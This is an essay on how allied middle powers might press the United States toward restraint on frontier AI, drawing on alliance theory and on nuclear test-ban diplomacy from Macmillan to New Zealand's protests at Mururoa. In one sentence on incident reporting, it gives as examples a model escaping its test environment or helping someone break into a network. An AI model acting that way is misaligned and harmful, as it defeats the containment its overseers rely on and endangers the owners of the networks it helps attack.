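# How allied middle powers shape great-power positions on AI restraint

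## Allies, patrons and limits on AI

Britain, Canada, Japan, the Netherlands and Norway all rely on the United States for much of their defence. Governments in that position have sometimes pressed the stronger ally to limit its weapons, and in the 2020s some began to press for limits on artificial intelligence as well. They have little leverage over the ally, and they have to keep working with it afterwards.

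A middle power is a state with real economic or diplomatic weight that cannot match the United States or China alone. The definition varies. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025) uses the G20 group of large economies minus the United States and China as a shorthand, but this works badly for studying alliances because it includes Russia and excludes Norway and New Zealand. Definitions of small states vary too. In *Small states, great power?*, Long (2017) found that some studies counted Turkey and Spain as small while others looked only at island microstates. Long preferred to ask which state is weaker in a given relationship, which is the sensible test here too.

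An ally is a state that has exchanged promises of military support with another, usually by treaty. A patron is the stronger ally on which a state relies for its security. Some patrons also offer extended deterrence, a promise to defend the ally with nuclear weapons if necessary. The United States is the patron that matters most for AI because it leads in the technology and has defence treaties with the rest of NATO, Japan, South Korea, Australia and others. China has one mutual-defence treaty, with North Korea, so nearly every middle power that wants to change China's position must do so without being its ally. Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank, puts the average life of American alliances since the Second World War at more than 40 years, compared with less than 10 for alliances among other states between 1815 and 1944. Both sides therefore know that a quarrel over weapons is one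 episode in a long relationship.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A developer trains such a model by running huge quantities of text, code and other data through a neural network and adjusting the network's internal numbers, called weights, until it performs well. Training the model and running it for millions of users both take vast numbers of specialised chips. These chips and the data centres that house them are called compute. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) says that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI on its own, but that a group of them could keep some freedom of choice. An AI Frontiers essay is more pessimistic, saying that middle powers' access depends on the great powers' foreign and trade policies because middle powers don't control the compute, the weights or the advanced systems. It adds that a place in the supply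 chain can still be valuable. A place is most valuable at a chokepoint, a step controlled by so few suppliers that stopping it stops the rest of the chain.

### What an ally could ask for

Restraint is a limit that a state accepts, by law, policy or practice, on building, testing, holding or using a technology. Requests for restraint on AI differ a good deal in how much the patron would have to give up.

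The least demanding measure for the patron is disclosure and incident reporting. The patron's government would have its developers tell others what they have built, what dangers they found in it and what has gone wrong, such as a model escaping its test environment or helping someone break into a network. The patron gives up some secrecy but no capabilities. Strictly speaking, this is hardly restraint, since a developer could report a danger faithfully and continue the work.

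Independent testing means that someone other than the developer examines a model. In its most demanding form, pre-release testing, a government or other outside body does this before the developer offers the model to users. This takes time and requires a company to let outsiders probe its most valuable property. Testing restrains the developer if a regulator can hold back the release after a bad result, but if the testers can only report to the company, the company still decides whether to release the model.

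Most people who compare AI with arms control are thinking of limits on capability or use. A state might agree not to train models beyond some threshold, or not to let software decide on the launch of a nuclear weapon. A patron that accepts such a limit gives up something it could have had, and it will want to know whether its rival has done the same. Checking this would require disclosure and testing, so an ally has reason to seek those even when its real aim is a limit. This is also a reason to read communiqués with care, since a government that asked for limits may have obtained only a reporting scheme, which is a partial gain.

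For most of 2026, Washington opposed binding international rules on AI. A senior State Department official rejected a global framework in June, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). Stan's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (2026) reported US plans to press other governments not to set up new oversight bodies. Several allies still sought common rules, as the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) illustrates.

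### Abandonment and entrapment

Glenn Snyder gave the standard account of the risk an ally takes when it contradicts its patron. *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (Snyder 1984) describes a tension between two fears, abandonment and entrapment, and credits both concepts to a 1981 book by Michael Mandelbaum. Abandonment is the fear that the patron will reduce or withdraw its protection. Entrapment is the fear of being dragged into the patron's conflicts, including ones in which the ally has little or no stake.

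Steps that ease an ally's fear of being abandoned by its patron tend to increase its fear of being drawn into the patron's conflicts, and vice versa. If the ally firmly backs its patron in a dispute, the patron has more reason to stand by it. But confidence in that support may also lead the patron to take bigger risks, and the ally will share the consequences. If the ally holds back, it stays further from the fight, but the patron may start to question whether the alliance is worthwhile.

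Which ally gives way depends largely on which one needs the other more. Snyder illustrates this with France before 1914. France needed Russia more than Russia needed France, so it tightened that alliance by raising its own commitment. Britain needed France more than France needed Britain, so France strengthened that tie by extracting a firmer British commitment. Snyder adds that a state has more bargaining power over its ally when its own commitment is vague than when it is firm, a disadvantage familiar to any government waiting for a clear American promise.

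NATO's history is full of disputes, although that reasoning implies that American allies should be deferential. Snyder explained this by arguing that the stronger ally is less dependent directly but more dependent indirectly. The United States did not need European armies to defend American soil, but it had a strong interest in containing Soviet power and needed Western Europe to do so. Allies can also disagree with their patron more safely when they doubt it will leave. Snyder thought the alliance dilemma was milder in a world of two superpowers than in a world of several great powers, and he gave this as a major reason why conflict within NATO persisted.

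There is some evidence that Washington also feels indirectly dependent on its partners in AI. *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (2026) describes a draft State Department letter, seen by Reuters, to the 35 signatories of an American statement on AI. It warned that countries that also joined Beijing's rival framework would lose their place in the American-led coalition, and the aim was to deprive China of resources for building advanced AI. Washington would have had little reason to draft the letter if it needed nothing from those 35 countries. But the letter also shows how the two fears can work together, because partners threatened with exclusion can avoid it only by taking a side in somebody else's contest.

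Peh, Park and Paik (2026) argue in *Navigating the Twin Risks in Alliance Security Dilemma* that weak allies fear both abandonment and entrapment more than their patrons do, because they lack the means to prevent or escape either. The textbook view is that weak allies worry about abandonment and strong ones about entrapment. The American record supports the paper's argument. According to RAND's *Do Alliances and Partnerships Entangle the United States in Conflict?*, scholars have not identified any war into which an ally emboldened by an American commitment drew the United States, and Washington has attached conditions to its promises where it saw that danger. Japan, by contrast, hosted American bases in the late 1950s and feared that they would pull it into a conflict with the Soviet Union or China, but its treaty gave it no way to influence what the Americans did.

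Peh and colleagues examine three options for a highly dependent ally, which are consulting inside the alliance, appealing to other countries and international bodies, and dealing directly with the adversary, all accompanied by visible signs of loyalty. They leave out the threat to quit the alliance, which such a state can hardly make. One of their examples is the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1954–55, when Australia, Canada and New Zealand urged Washington to make the Chinese Nationalists withdraw from disputed islands off the mainland. The Nationalists left the Dachen islands in February 1955 but kept Quemoy and Matsu. The three allies therefore got at most part of what they wanted, and military pressure from the mainland was much of the reason.

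These studies concern wars and near-wars, in which the danger to the ally is close and easy to see, so they apply less directly to AI. Entrapment would mean suffering the results of a race between Washington and Beijing, perhaps a serious accident with a model the ally had no say over. Abandonment could mean losing access to chips and models as well as military support. AI Frontiers argues that if the great powers lock away their best systems, middle powers "must pick a patron to stay in the game". China was not opposed to international oversight of AI within the United Nations, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), so an ally that argues for such oversight may be embarrassed to find itself closer to its patron's rival than to its patron.

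### Small allies inside a large government

Snyder set domestic politics aside and treated each state as a single rational actor. His account therefore leaves out the route by which allies have often got their way in Washington, which Robert Keohane had already described in a 1971 article, "The Big Influence of Small Allies". According to Long's summary, Keohane argued that American foreign policy comes out of an open and divided process, and that leaders of small states could appeal to American missionary zeal or court a single agency with narrow interests. Portugal, for instance, used its influence with branches of the American military to extract resources and pursue wider aims.

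When an ally has something that one part of the American government values, such as a base, officials in that part have their own reasons to argue the ally's case against other departments, while the ally takes a single position. Keohane (1974), in *Transgovernmental Relations and International Organizations*, called this an asymmetry of coherence, which a small state can use to counter the asymmetry of power. The states that had exploited it included Spain, Nationalist China, Israel and Canada.

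Allies still have the openings that Keohane described half a century ago. James's *Influencing the United States* reworks his account from the junior ally's side and sorts the tactics into bargaining, lobbying (direct, indirect or through a diaspora) and bonding (political and institutional). Lawfare's *America's Ally Problem* notes that the American system offers foreigners many access points, and treats Israel as the most skilled at using them. A bill with aid for Israel passed the Senate by 79 votes to 18 in April 2024, and would have won more votes without the more controversial aid to Ukraine.

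All this is harder to apply to restraint, because the best-known successes are cases of allies getting more money, weapons or support against a neighbour from the United States. A military service that wants to keep a base will happily argue for a generous deal with the host, but it is much less obvious which agency would argue for giving up a capability. Washington was certainly divided over AI in 2025, when AI Frontiers described factions competing for dominance from one decision to the next, but they disagreed over whether to beat China by guarding the technology or by selling it. Gold (2026) is more promising for an ally, judging in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* that the White House and its supporters were "lonely" in wanting AI to accelerate without government ground rules. If that is right, allies can talk to other people who do want such rules.

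Long also sees limits to this kind of borrowed power. A small state cannot realistically change a great power's overall disposition, but it may change a specific policy, especially one that is vital to the small state and marginal to the great power. Frontier AI is not marginal to Washington, so an ally would do better to request something narrow, such as a particular test or reporting channel, than to demand that the United States slow down.

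### Four methods

Allies that wanted restraint from a patron have used four methods. One is to persuade it through alliance meetings and sympathetic officials. Another is to refuse it something, such as a port, a test site or a component. Refusal is the clearest use of leverage, the ability to change another state's choice by giving or withholding something it values.

They can also write rules without the patron. They hope the rules will create a norm, a shared expectation about what states should do, that puts pressure even on governments that never signed. Part of that pressure is stigma, the political damage a state suffers for using or holding something that many states have condemned. Finally, they can offer exceptions in exchange for signatures. The patron's allies may want to join a ban but worry about interoperability, the ability of allied forces to operate together even when different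 rules bind them. The treaty's drafters then accept a clause that lets members keep working alongside a non-member, and more allies sign in return.

Most of this fits Long's classification of small-state power, which includes lobbying a great power, withholding a resource and forming coalitions. Trading exceptions falls somewhere between lobbying and forming a coalition. Long thinks a coalition is unlikely to change a great power's conduct when fundamental interests are at stake, though it may still influence other states and shape the agenda. A further difficulty is that a pact on frontier AI among countries that build hardly any of it would initially limit very little, whereas many of the states that renounce landmines give up weapons they own. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) describes middle powers as increasingly aware that they need to cooperate,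 but Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs both the United States and China on board to secure global guardrails.

It is hard to judge whether any of the four has worked because, as Long points out, crediting an ally with influence means showing that the great power would have acted differently without it. A patron that gives up a weapon after its allies have condemned it may simply have stopped needing the weapon. The order of events, the internal record and what the patron buys next are better evidence than public statements, since ministers like to claim credit and patrons seldom grant it.

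## Persuading a patron from inside the alliance

Britain's part in the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 is the best-documented case of an ally urging restraint on the United States. The treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground. Harold Macmillan, Prime Minister from 1957 to 1963, pressed President Dwight Eisenhower and then President John F. Kennedy for a ban. The State Department's Office of the Historian has published much of their private correspondence, so readers can compare what Macmillan asked for with what he got.

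All this time Britain needed American nuclear help. The McMahon Act of 1946 had cut it off from American weapons secrets. Congress relaxed the Act in mid-1958, and that July the two governments signed a Mutual Defence Agreement under which Washington shared information on warhead design. In December 1962 Kennedy cancelled Skybolt, the air-launched missile Britain had been counting on, and Macmillan met him at Nassau in the Bahamas. The Prime Minister's Office file *PREM 11/4229* records that they provisionally agreed on Polaris, a submarine-launched missile, as the substitute. Three months later Macmillan sent Kennedy his most important letter on the test ban, which opened with praise for the Nassau agreement.

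### Terms for a moratorium, 1958

At first, Macmillan was no keener than Eisenhower to stop nuclear testing. On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing if the United States and Britain did the same. The announcement put Washington under great political pressure, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents. Eisenhower and Macmillan first agreed with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to hold a conference of scientists in Geneva on how to detect tests. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) notes that a moratorium took hold seven months after the Soviet announcement, following many hurried tests.

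American officials disagreed about whether to stop. In a 1958 discussion recorded in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*, one participant warned that few countries would want to be America's allies or host its bases, and that isolation was a greater danger than a massive atomic attack. Donald Quarles, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, replied that the United States would lose militarily by stopping. Officials in Washington were therefore already using allied opinion to argue for stopping, and some of them had no particular interest in Britain.

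That August, Macmillan worried that the Americans would stop testing too soon. Britain was about to hold more tests and still had to learn how to make its warheads lighter and less vulnerable. In *Message From Macmillan to Eisenhower*, he said he could accept a suspension "with a clear conscience" if the United States supplied the information that Britain would no longer be able to get for itself. He wanted to know whether the newly amended American law would allow this, and Eisenhower assured him that it would. Macmillan wrote to the Secretary of State that he was ready to join on 21 August, a date given in *Telegram Dulte 4 From John Foster Dulles at USUN* (Dulles, 1958). In *Message From Macmillan to John Foster Dulles*, he also thanked the Americans for accommodating Britain on the starting date.

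Some historians conclude that Britain took up arms control only after it had its hydrogen bomb and its American agreement. Richard Moore, in *So sophisticated and so barbarous*, disputes this, arguing from the archives that Britain was always reluctant to test and that Macmillan literally prayed for a ban. The letters of August 1958 give some support to the harsher view, since Macmillan made his consent depend on weapons information. But in the same correspondence he also objected that the West might give up testing before the Russians had accepted international controls on their own territory. He seems to have wanted a ban, but with Britain's deterrent secured first.

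### How many inspections?

Anyone can detect a large explosion in the atmosphere from far away. An underground explosion is harder to identify because it looks much like a small earthquake on a seismograph, and sometimes only a visit to the site could tell the two apart. The West wanted the right to inspect sites in the Soviet Union. In Moscow in early 1959, Khrushchev told Macmillan that this was a cover for espionage, because any of some 2,000 earthquakes a year could serve as a pretext. Macmillan suggested capping the number of inspections, and Khrushchev found the idea interesting.

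Macmillan took the idea to Eisenhower at Camp David that March. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* from that meeting, James Killian, Eisenhower's science adviser, said that data from an underground test series had raised the number of earthquakes needing a check each year from somewhere between 20 and 100 to about 1,500. In theory, a cheat could also muffle an explosion so that it appeared to be a tenth of its true size or less. Christian Herter, the Acting Secretary of State, said that so much uncertainty made it very difficult to set a realistic ceiling.

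Macmillan then asked whether a ban on atmospheric tests alone might be enough as a first step. It would get rid of fallout, it might still discourage other countries from building a bomb, and it would hardly need inspectors. Quarles liked this, and John McCone, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, thought that seven or eight control posts in the Soviet Union would be enough. Both men wanted to continue some work underground. The main idea of the 1963 treaty was thus already being discussed four years early, and it appealed to the Americans most doubtful about a full ban. Macmillan also proposed signing a full ban and relying on the right to withdraw if the controls failed. Eisenhower thought this imprudent because world opinion would make it very hard to withdraw.

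A year later, in what was probably his best moment, Macmillan returned to Camp David. He wanted a joint declaration committing both governments to a treaty on the tests that instruments could detect and a temporary moratorium on the smaller underground ones. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion* records Eisenhower saying that some people in his government opposed any moratorium, and that he "had simply told them that this was the policy". Eisenhower limited the moratorium to two years. He also admitted he was relieved, because he had feared that Macmillan was coming "to try to sell him the full Russian line". Macmillan told the Commons on 1 April 1960 that the negotiations had needed fresh impetus and that the two leaders had accepted the principle of the moratorium (Hansard, 1960).

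It is unclear how far Macmillan changed Eisenhower's mind, since the Americans had already prepared a paper that Macmillan found close to British ideas. Little came of it. Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane on 1 May, and the Paris summit collapsed two weeks later.

### Christmas Island

The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing in September 1961, and Kennedy wanted to be ready to test in the atmosphere again. The Americans wanted to use Christmas Island, a British possession in the Pacific, which gave Macmillan leverage he usually lacked.

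The two leaders were due to meet in Bermuda in December. The Office of the Historian's *Objectives and Scope Paper Prepared in the Department of State* lists British agreement to renewed atmospheric testing among the American aims, and reports strong majority opposition in Britain to "testing for the mere sake of testing". The drafters concluded that they had to persuade Macmillan of the military need so thoroughly that he could persuade the British public. In a letter of 16 November, Macmillan had asked for two preliminary steps, a reconnaissance of the island and a review of the test programme by experts from both countries. A State Department memorandum, summarised in a collection hosted by the human-rights group ICAAD, reports that the Americans had taken both steps before the meeting.

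On 18 January 1962 the British Cabinet agreed in principle to lend the island. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum Prepared by British Embassy, January 19* gives the terms. Britain wanted a new Western initiative on disarmament, a say in the wording of the announcement, and a joint technical committee to advise both leaders on whether tests were needed. Britain did not get a veto and did not really ask for one. The Cabinet expected someone in Parliament to ask who would make the final decision, and it hoped both governments would obscure the answer as far as possible. In private it accepted that neither government "would stand in the way of the other" if one decided that tests were necessary.

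On 7 February Macmillan and Kennedy sent Khrushchev joint letters urging progress at the coming Geneva disarmament conference, roughly the initiative Britain had wanted. On 27 February Kennedy told Macmillan that he had added two tests of complete missile systems, Polaris and Atlas. Macmillan replied that it was very short notice and a change of plan, but "in for a penny in for a pound", according to the notes to *Letter From President Kennedy to Prime Minister Macmillan*. He asked Kennedy to delay his speech by a day or two, to postpone the tests until early May, and to say in the speech that the two countries would offer a full test ban at Geneva. He was still unhappy in April and raised the missile tests again in a message reproduced in the Office of the Historian's *Telegram 5441 to London, April 12* (1962), but the American series began on 25 April.

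Just before that, the two leaders made a last public appeal to Khrushchev to accept inspection. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* traces the idea to a letter Macmillan sent on 20 March, which included a draft text. Macmillan could persuade Kennedy to make one more offer to the Russians but not to cancel a test.

The bargain looks worse for Britain if Moore, in *The British Government, Nuclear Testing, and the Arms Race, 1961–1962*, is right about the motives behind it. Moore finds no strong lobbying for tests from the British military or atomic scientists, and argues that ministers cited technical necessity because it was convenient, when their real reason was to support the United States. Britain also got to use the American site in Nevada for its own underground tests.

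By the summer Macmillan had adjusted his aims. In *Personal Message from Prime Minister Macmillan to President Kennedy, August 1*, he still believed that all tests should end and that the West could detect any significant Soviet series, whatever either country's scientists might say. But he recognised that Kennedy did not entirely agree and that Congress would refuse. He therefore backed Kennedy's suggestion of an atmospheric ban, provided the West also offered a comprehensive treaty. He also promised to look into keeping the Christmas Island installations in working order in case the Russians cheated. The two governments tabled both drafts at Geneva on 27 August 1962, seven weeks before the Cuban missile crisis.

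### The letters of spring 1963

Khrushchev reopened the question after the crisis. On 19 December he wrote to Kennedy that he would drop his absolute opposition to inspections but allow only two or three a year, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*. American and Soviet envoys arranged to meet in January. Britain had been a party to the negotiations since 1958, but when Macmillan learned of the meeting, he had to ask Kennedy whether Britain could take part, "if that is agreeable". The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* shows that Kennedy said yes the same day.

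By March the talks had stalled. The West had lowered its demand from twenty inspections a year to seven, and the Soviet Union had raised its offer from none to three. Macmillan thought he might be partly to blame. In Moscow in 1959 he had casually mentioned figures from twelve down to three, and Khrushchev had since treated the remark as a British offer.

Macmillan conceded in the thirteen-page *Letter from Macmillan to President Kennedy, March 16* that it was strictly the Russians' turn to move. He then tried to show that the gap between seven inspections a year and three mattered little. If Russia had about 25 unexplained seismic events each year, seven inspections gave nearly a one-in-four chance of catching a single secret test, five gave one in five, and three gave about one in nine. A series of tests would be easier to catch. He thought the Russians would not risk public exposure anyway,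 especially if a second agreement to stop the spread of nuclear weapons kept them out of German hands. He suggested settling on about five inspections, or letting each side carry unused ones over to the next year.

He also listed ways of restarting the talks. Most involved a meeting of the three leaders, but the last was to take "some further soundings", possibly by sending an emissary such as Averell Harriman, a former ambassador to Moscow, or the President's brother Robert. The British ambassador, David Ormsby Gore, whom Kennedy trusted, followed up in a private half-hour meeting with the President on 21 March, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the letter.

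Kennedy turned down most of Macmillan's proposals. In *Message From President Kennedy to Prime Minister Macmillan*, he judged that Khrushchev had too much on his hands, with a worsening quarrel with China and economic trouble at home, and that a sudden Western move on the quota might provoke a refusal. He did not want a summit just to settle the quota, and he was wary of tying the test ban to an agreement on the spread of nuclear weapons. But he liked the more flexible quota and enclosed a draft joint letter to Khrushchev.

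The two men then argued over a paragraph. In his version, Macmillan hinted that the three leaders might meet once the outstanding problems were clear. Kennedy, who had bad memories of the 1960 summit, insisted in *Telegram From President Kennedy to Prime Minister Macmillan* that they should meet only when agreement was very likely. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, thought the British draft had "a little more summitry than the original language" and wrote another, which Macmillan accepted on 15 April.

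The joint letter went to Moscow that night. It offered further talks at Geneva or, "alternatively, or at a later stage", to send very senior representatives who could speak for both leaders and deal with Khrushchev directly (Office of the Historian, *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, 1963). Khrushchev eventually agreed to the mission, and Kennedy announced it in a speech on 10 June. The Arms Control Association says there was little headway until that announcement. Macmillan told the Commons that the mission resulted from his and Kennedy's correspondence with Khrushchev (Hansard, 1963).

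That was true, but Kennedy had also written to Khrushchev separately, and in his reply on 30 April Khrushchev agreed to receive a personal representative, according to the notes to *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*. An American envoy might therefore have gone to Moscow without the joint letter. But Macmillan had suggested both a personal message of this kind and an envoy in March.

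### The Moscow talks

Harriman led the American team and Lord Hailsham, a Cabinet minister, led the British one. They met in London on 12 July. Harriman (1963), in *Telegram From the Embassy in the United Kingdom*, reported after a private talk that Macmillan still wanted a summit but understood that it should not hold up a treaty. Macmillan agreed to instruct Hailsham to support the American position on any point of disagreement. Hailsham told the Americans that he was instructed to accept whatever the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a ban covering the atmosphere, space and water. Macmillan also accepted that Harriman should discuss China with Khrushchev alone, and volunteered that discussions of Laos and Cuba would go better without Hailsham too.

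When the talks opened on 15 July, Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections, leaving the limited ban as the only treaty available. Harriman quickly concluded that Khrushchev would sign it without the East-West non-aggression pact he had also been seeking, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the meeting. The years of argument over whether there should be seven inspections or three had no bearing on the final text. Duncan Wilson, a British diplomat at the talks, described Harriman as "master of the discussions" throughout, according to *Memorandum from Barnett to Sullivan, July 30*. Harriman, Hailsham and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, initialled the treaty on 25 July; Hansard (1963) reprints the communiqué. The foreign ministers signed the treaty in Moscow on 5 August. France stayed out, and in 1966 it resumed testing in the atmosphere.

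### How much credit Macmillan deserves

In *Cooperation among Democracies* (1995), Thomas Risse-Kappen counts the test-ban negotiations of 1958–63 among the cases in which Europeans affected American decisions at a time of undisputed American supremacy. According to the publisher's summary, the book identifies three mechanisms of influence: norms of consultation, the use of domestic pressures for leverage, and cross-border coalitions of officials and social groups.

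The letters support the first two quite well. Kennedy often wrote to Khrushchev alone, but on the test ban he exchanged drafts with London and argued over single sentences. The influence of British domestic politics is clearest in the briefing for Bermuda, where American officials built their case for testing around what Macmillan could defend at home. Coalitions among officials are harder to see in letters between leaders. Eisenhower's advisers were divided, but the published exchanges do not show the British organising one side against the other.

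*Kennedy, Macmillan and the Nuclear Test-Ban Debate, 1961-63* (Oliver, 1997) argues instead that the two leaders kept a broad unity of purpose, which eventually produced the treaty, despite friction caused by domestic politics and different ideas about how to win the Cold War. If that is right, Macmillan was mostly encouraging a president who already agreed with him. Ashton's *Kennedy, Macmillan and the Cold War* argues that the British wanted a partnership while Kennedy's administration wanted more centralised control of the alliance. Hailsham's instructions seem to fit Ashton's account much better.

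Other explanations don't depend on Macmillan. Documents published by the National Security Archive show how much fallout large tests produced and how heavily world opinion weighed. They also show that senior officials under both presidents believed a ban would favour the United States because it was ahead. Salem Press, a reference publisher, stresses the Cuban missile crisis, after which both Kennedy and Khrushchev saw the need for a treaty. The crisis helps explain why Khrushchev moved in December 1962, but it can't explain the Western draft of a limited ban, which was older. Fallout explains the draft better, because a ban on atmospheric tests dealt with what the public feared and needed no inspectors. Pressure was also growing in the United States. At the end of May 1963, according to an account published by the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, 34 senators proposed a resolution in favour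 of a partial ban.

Macmillan probably had little effect on the treaty's contents. He wanted a ban on all tests and did not get it, and the Americans had their own reasons for preferring a limited one. There is better evidence that he affected its timing. He kept proposing a next step whenever Washington was inclined to hold off, most clearly in March 1963, when Kennedy's first instinct was that Khrushchev would have to wait. The timing could have mattered a great deal, because Kennedy was dead by the end of November and Khrushchev lost power the following October, so a delay of one year might have become a delay of many.

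### The appeal to the Senate, 1999

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 contained the full ban Macmillan had sought. President Bill Clinton signed it, but the United States could not ratify it without a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Britain, France and Germany had all ratified in 1998. On 8 October 1999, with a Senate vote days away, Jacques Chirac, Tony Blair and Gerhard Schröder published a joint article in the *New York Times* urging senators to approve the treaty. They argued that rejection would encourage countries seeking the bomb, take the pressure off those still hesitating to ratify, and expose a serious division within NATO.

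The Senate rejected the treaty on 13 October, with 48 senators in favor and 51 against. Ratification needed 67 votes. Bower (2008), in *An Invitation to Struggle*, notes that observers considered this the worst foreign policy defeat of Clinton's presidency.

Three of America's closest allies, two of them nuclear powers, had made a clear public request that the President agreed with, and it had no visible effect. Part of the trouble was that Republican leaders had scheduled the vote at short notice, and most senators had taken a position by the time the article appeared. Senators also had less reason than a president to accommodate allies. A president who refuses Britain may soon need its help, but a senator opposed to the treaty had to deal with party leaders and voters, and few of those voters would have minded disappointing Chirac. The treaty's opponents doubted that anyone could detect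 small cheating or maintain old warheads indefinitely without tests, and allied solidarity did not resolve either doubt. Uncertain detection was still causing the grave difficulties in the Senate that Herter had warned Macmillan about forty years earlier, in 1959.

The allies did not get the legal commitment they had asked for, but the United States had stopped nuclear testing in 1992 and did not resume it under Clinton or his successor.

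### Lobbying against no first use

Allies have also used their access to argue against restraint. A no-first-use policy is a promise not to use nuclear weapons unless an enemy uses them first. The United States has never made this promise, partly because it has long told allies that it might answer even a conventional attack on them with nuclear weapons. An ally whose neighbor has a stronger conventional army may think the promise would weaken its protection.

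Barack Obama considered adopting a policy of no first use of nuclear weapons in the summer of 2016. The *Washington Post* reported that August that Japan, South Korea, Britain and France had objected in private, and that the Japanese Prime Minister, Shinzo Abe, had raised it with the American commander in the Pacific. Abe denied raising it. Obama's secretaries of state, defence and energy also opposed the change, according to the *New York Times*, and he dropped the idea.

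Joe Biden wrote during the 2020 campaign that deterring a nuclear attack, and if necessary retaliating for one, should be the sole purpose of American nuclear weapons. In October 2021 the *Financial Times* reported that Britain, France, Germany, Japan and Australia were lobbying his administration against such a change, and that allies had replied very negatively to an American questionnaire on the subject. Biden's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the official statement of nuclear policy, rejected both no first use and a sole-purpose declaration for the time being, but kept the latter as a goal to pursue with allies.

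The allies appear to have done better here than Macmillan did, though the evidence is largely press reports of private conversations, and Obama's own cabinet might well have been enough to stop him. They also had an easier task, because they were asking the United States to carry on as before and the Pentagon agreed with them. Their anxiety helped too, since Washington worries that an ally that stops trusting American protection may build its own bomb. By contrast, an ally that asks for restraint has reason to ask quietly, because it fears being abandoned. Some allies may likewise press Washington to keep a military advantage in AI that they expect to benefit from, and American officials who dislike limits will readily quote them.

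### When persuasion works

A divided government helps an ally, as Keohane's work on small allies would predict, but how much depends on who has the power to decide. Eisenhower could overrule the doubters in 1960 because they worked for him, while Clinton could not in 1999 because they held more than a third of the Senate. An ally is therefore more likely to get something a president can grant on his own authority. For AI, this favours an arrangement on testing or incident reports over a treaty. This approach helps less when the president is the main opponent, and Gold's judgement that the White House was isolated on AI ground rules in 2026 suggests that allies should spend more time in Congress than Macmillan did.

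Macmillan probably needed a sympathetic president in 1963. He wrote to Kennedy as someone who shared his purpose, and most of the letters are about how to achieve it. Nothing in them suggests that he could have persuaded a president who thought a test ban was a mistake.

An ally also does better with something to trade, but it may still gain little, as Britain did over Christmas Island. Britain had a site that the Americans badly wanted and a public that disliked the tests, but it also relied on the United States for warhead designs. It got consultation, careful wording and another approach to Moscow. It might have got more by making use of the island conditional on a particular limit, such as leaving out the missile tests. The Cabinet gave up that option in January by promising not to stand in the way, so Macmillan could only complain in February.

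An ally can often tell fairly early that persuasion is failing. One sign is that its requests shrink to dates and phrasing, as Macmillan's did when he asked for a speech to be delayed by a day or two. Another is that the patron stops debating whether the limit is desirable and starts citing other people's objections. "Congress would not accept it" was the answer to a full test ban in August 1962, and it was still the answer in 1999. Technical objections can also multiply as agreement gets closer. Macmillan complained to Kennedy that somebody always found "a new scientific theory" just as a solution came near. Some of those theories were correct, so an ally needs its own experts to judge them. Britain had such experts, and Moore describes extensive British scientific work on detecting tests.

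These signs appeared well before the 1963 treaty, and they were accurate warnings about the comprehensive ban that Macmillan had wanted. He noticed them in time and put his effort into the limited ban that Kennedy could get through the Senate, which approved it that September by 80 votes to 19.

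## Refusing a nuclear ally: French tests and American warships

In 1962 Macmillan's British Cabinet promised not to stand in the way of American nuclear tests. In 1973 New Zealand sent a frigate to protest against French tests, and in 1985 it turned away an American destroyer. Unlike the United States, France did not protect New Zealand, though it was a fellow Western power. Turning away the destroyer had far worse consequences for New Zealand than protesting against the French tests.

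### Frigates and a lawsuit, 1973–74

France tested its first bombs in Algeria and moved its programme to the South Pacific after Algerian independence, according to the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Taking a nuclear free policy to the world*. France had not signed the 1963 treaty banning atmospheric tests, so it exploded bombs in the air above Mururoa, an atoll in French Polynesia, and fallout drifted across the region.

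In May 1973 Australia and New Zealand each sued France at the International Court of Justice. Australia asked the Court to declare further atmospheric tests unlawful and order France to stop. New Zealand asked for a declaration that the fallout violated its rights. France answered that the Court plainly had no jurisdiction and sent nobody to argue the case. On 22 June the Court issued an interim order that, pending its final decision, France should avoid tests that dropped fallout on either country. France ignored the order and tested that summer and the next, according to the summary of both cases in the Court's *Nuclear Tests Case (New Zealand v. France)*.

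Norman Kirk, New Zealand's Prime Minister, then sent the navy. He decided to station two frigates in turn in international waters outside the test area with a Cabinet minister aboard, and chose the minister, Fraser Colman, by drawing a name from a hat, according to NZHistory's *HMNZS Otago sails for Mururoa test zone*. HMNZS Otago left on 28 June with 242 crew. According to Veterans' Affairs New Zealand, Australia lent a tanker to refuel the ships, without which the 4,700-kilometre voyage would have been hard to sustain. The crew were on station when France set off a bomb on 21 July. The frigates could not prevent a test and did not try. Their purpose was publicity, and they drew a lot of it by having a minister watch a nuclear explosion from a warship.

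On 8 June 1974 the office of the new French president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, announced that France would be able to move to underground explosions once that summer's series was over. Giscard repeated the point in a letter to New Zealand's Prime Minister and at a press conference, and his foreign and defence ministers made similar statements. Australia told the Court that these remarks still left room for more atmospheric tests. But on 20 December the Court held, by nine votes to six, that a state can bind itself by a public declaration if it intends to be bound, even if nobody offers anything in return or formally accepts. France had publicly said it would stop atmospheric testing and other states were entitled to rely on that, so it was legally bound to stop. The Court concluded that Australia and New Zealand therefore had what they wanted and that there was nothing left to decide.

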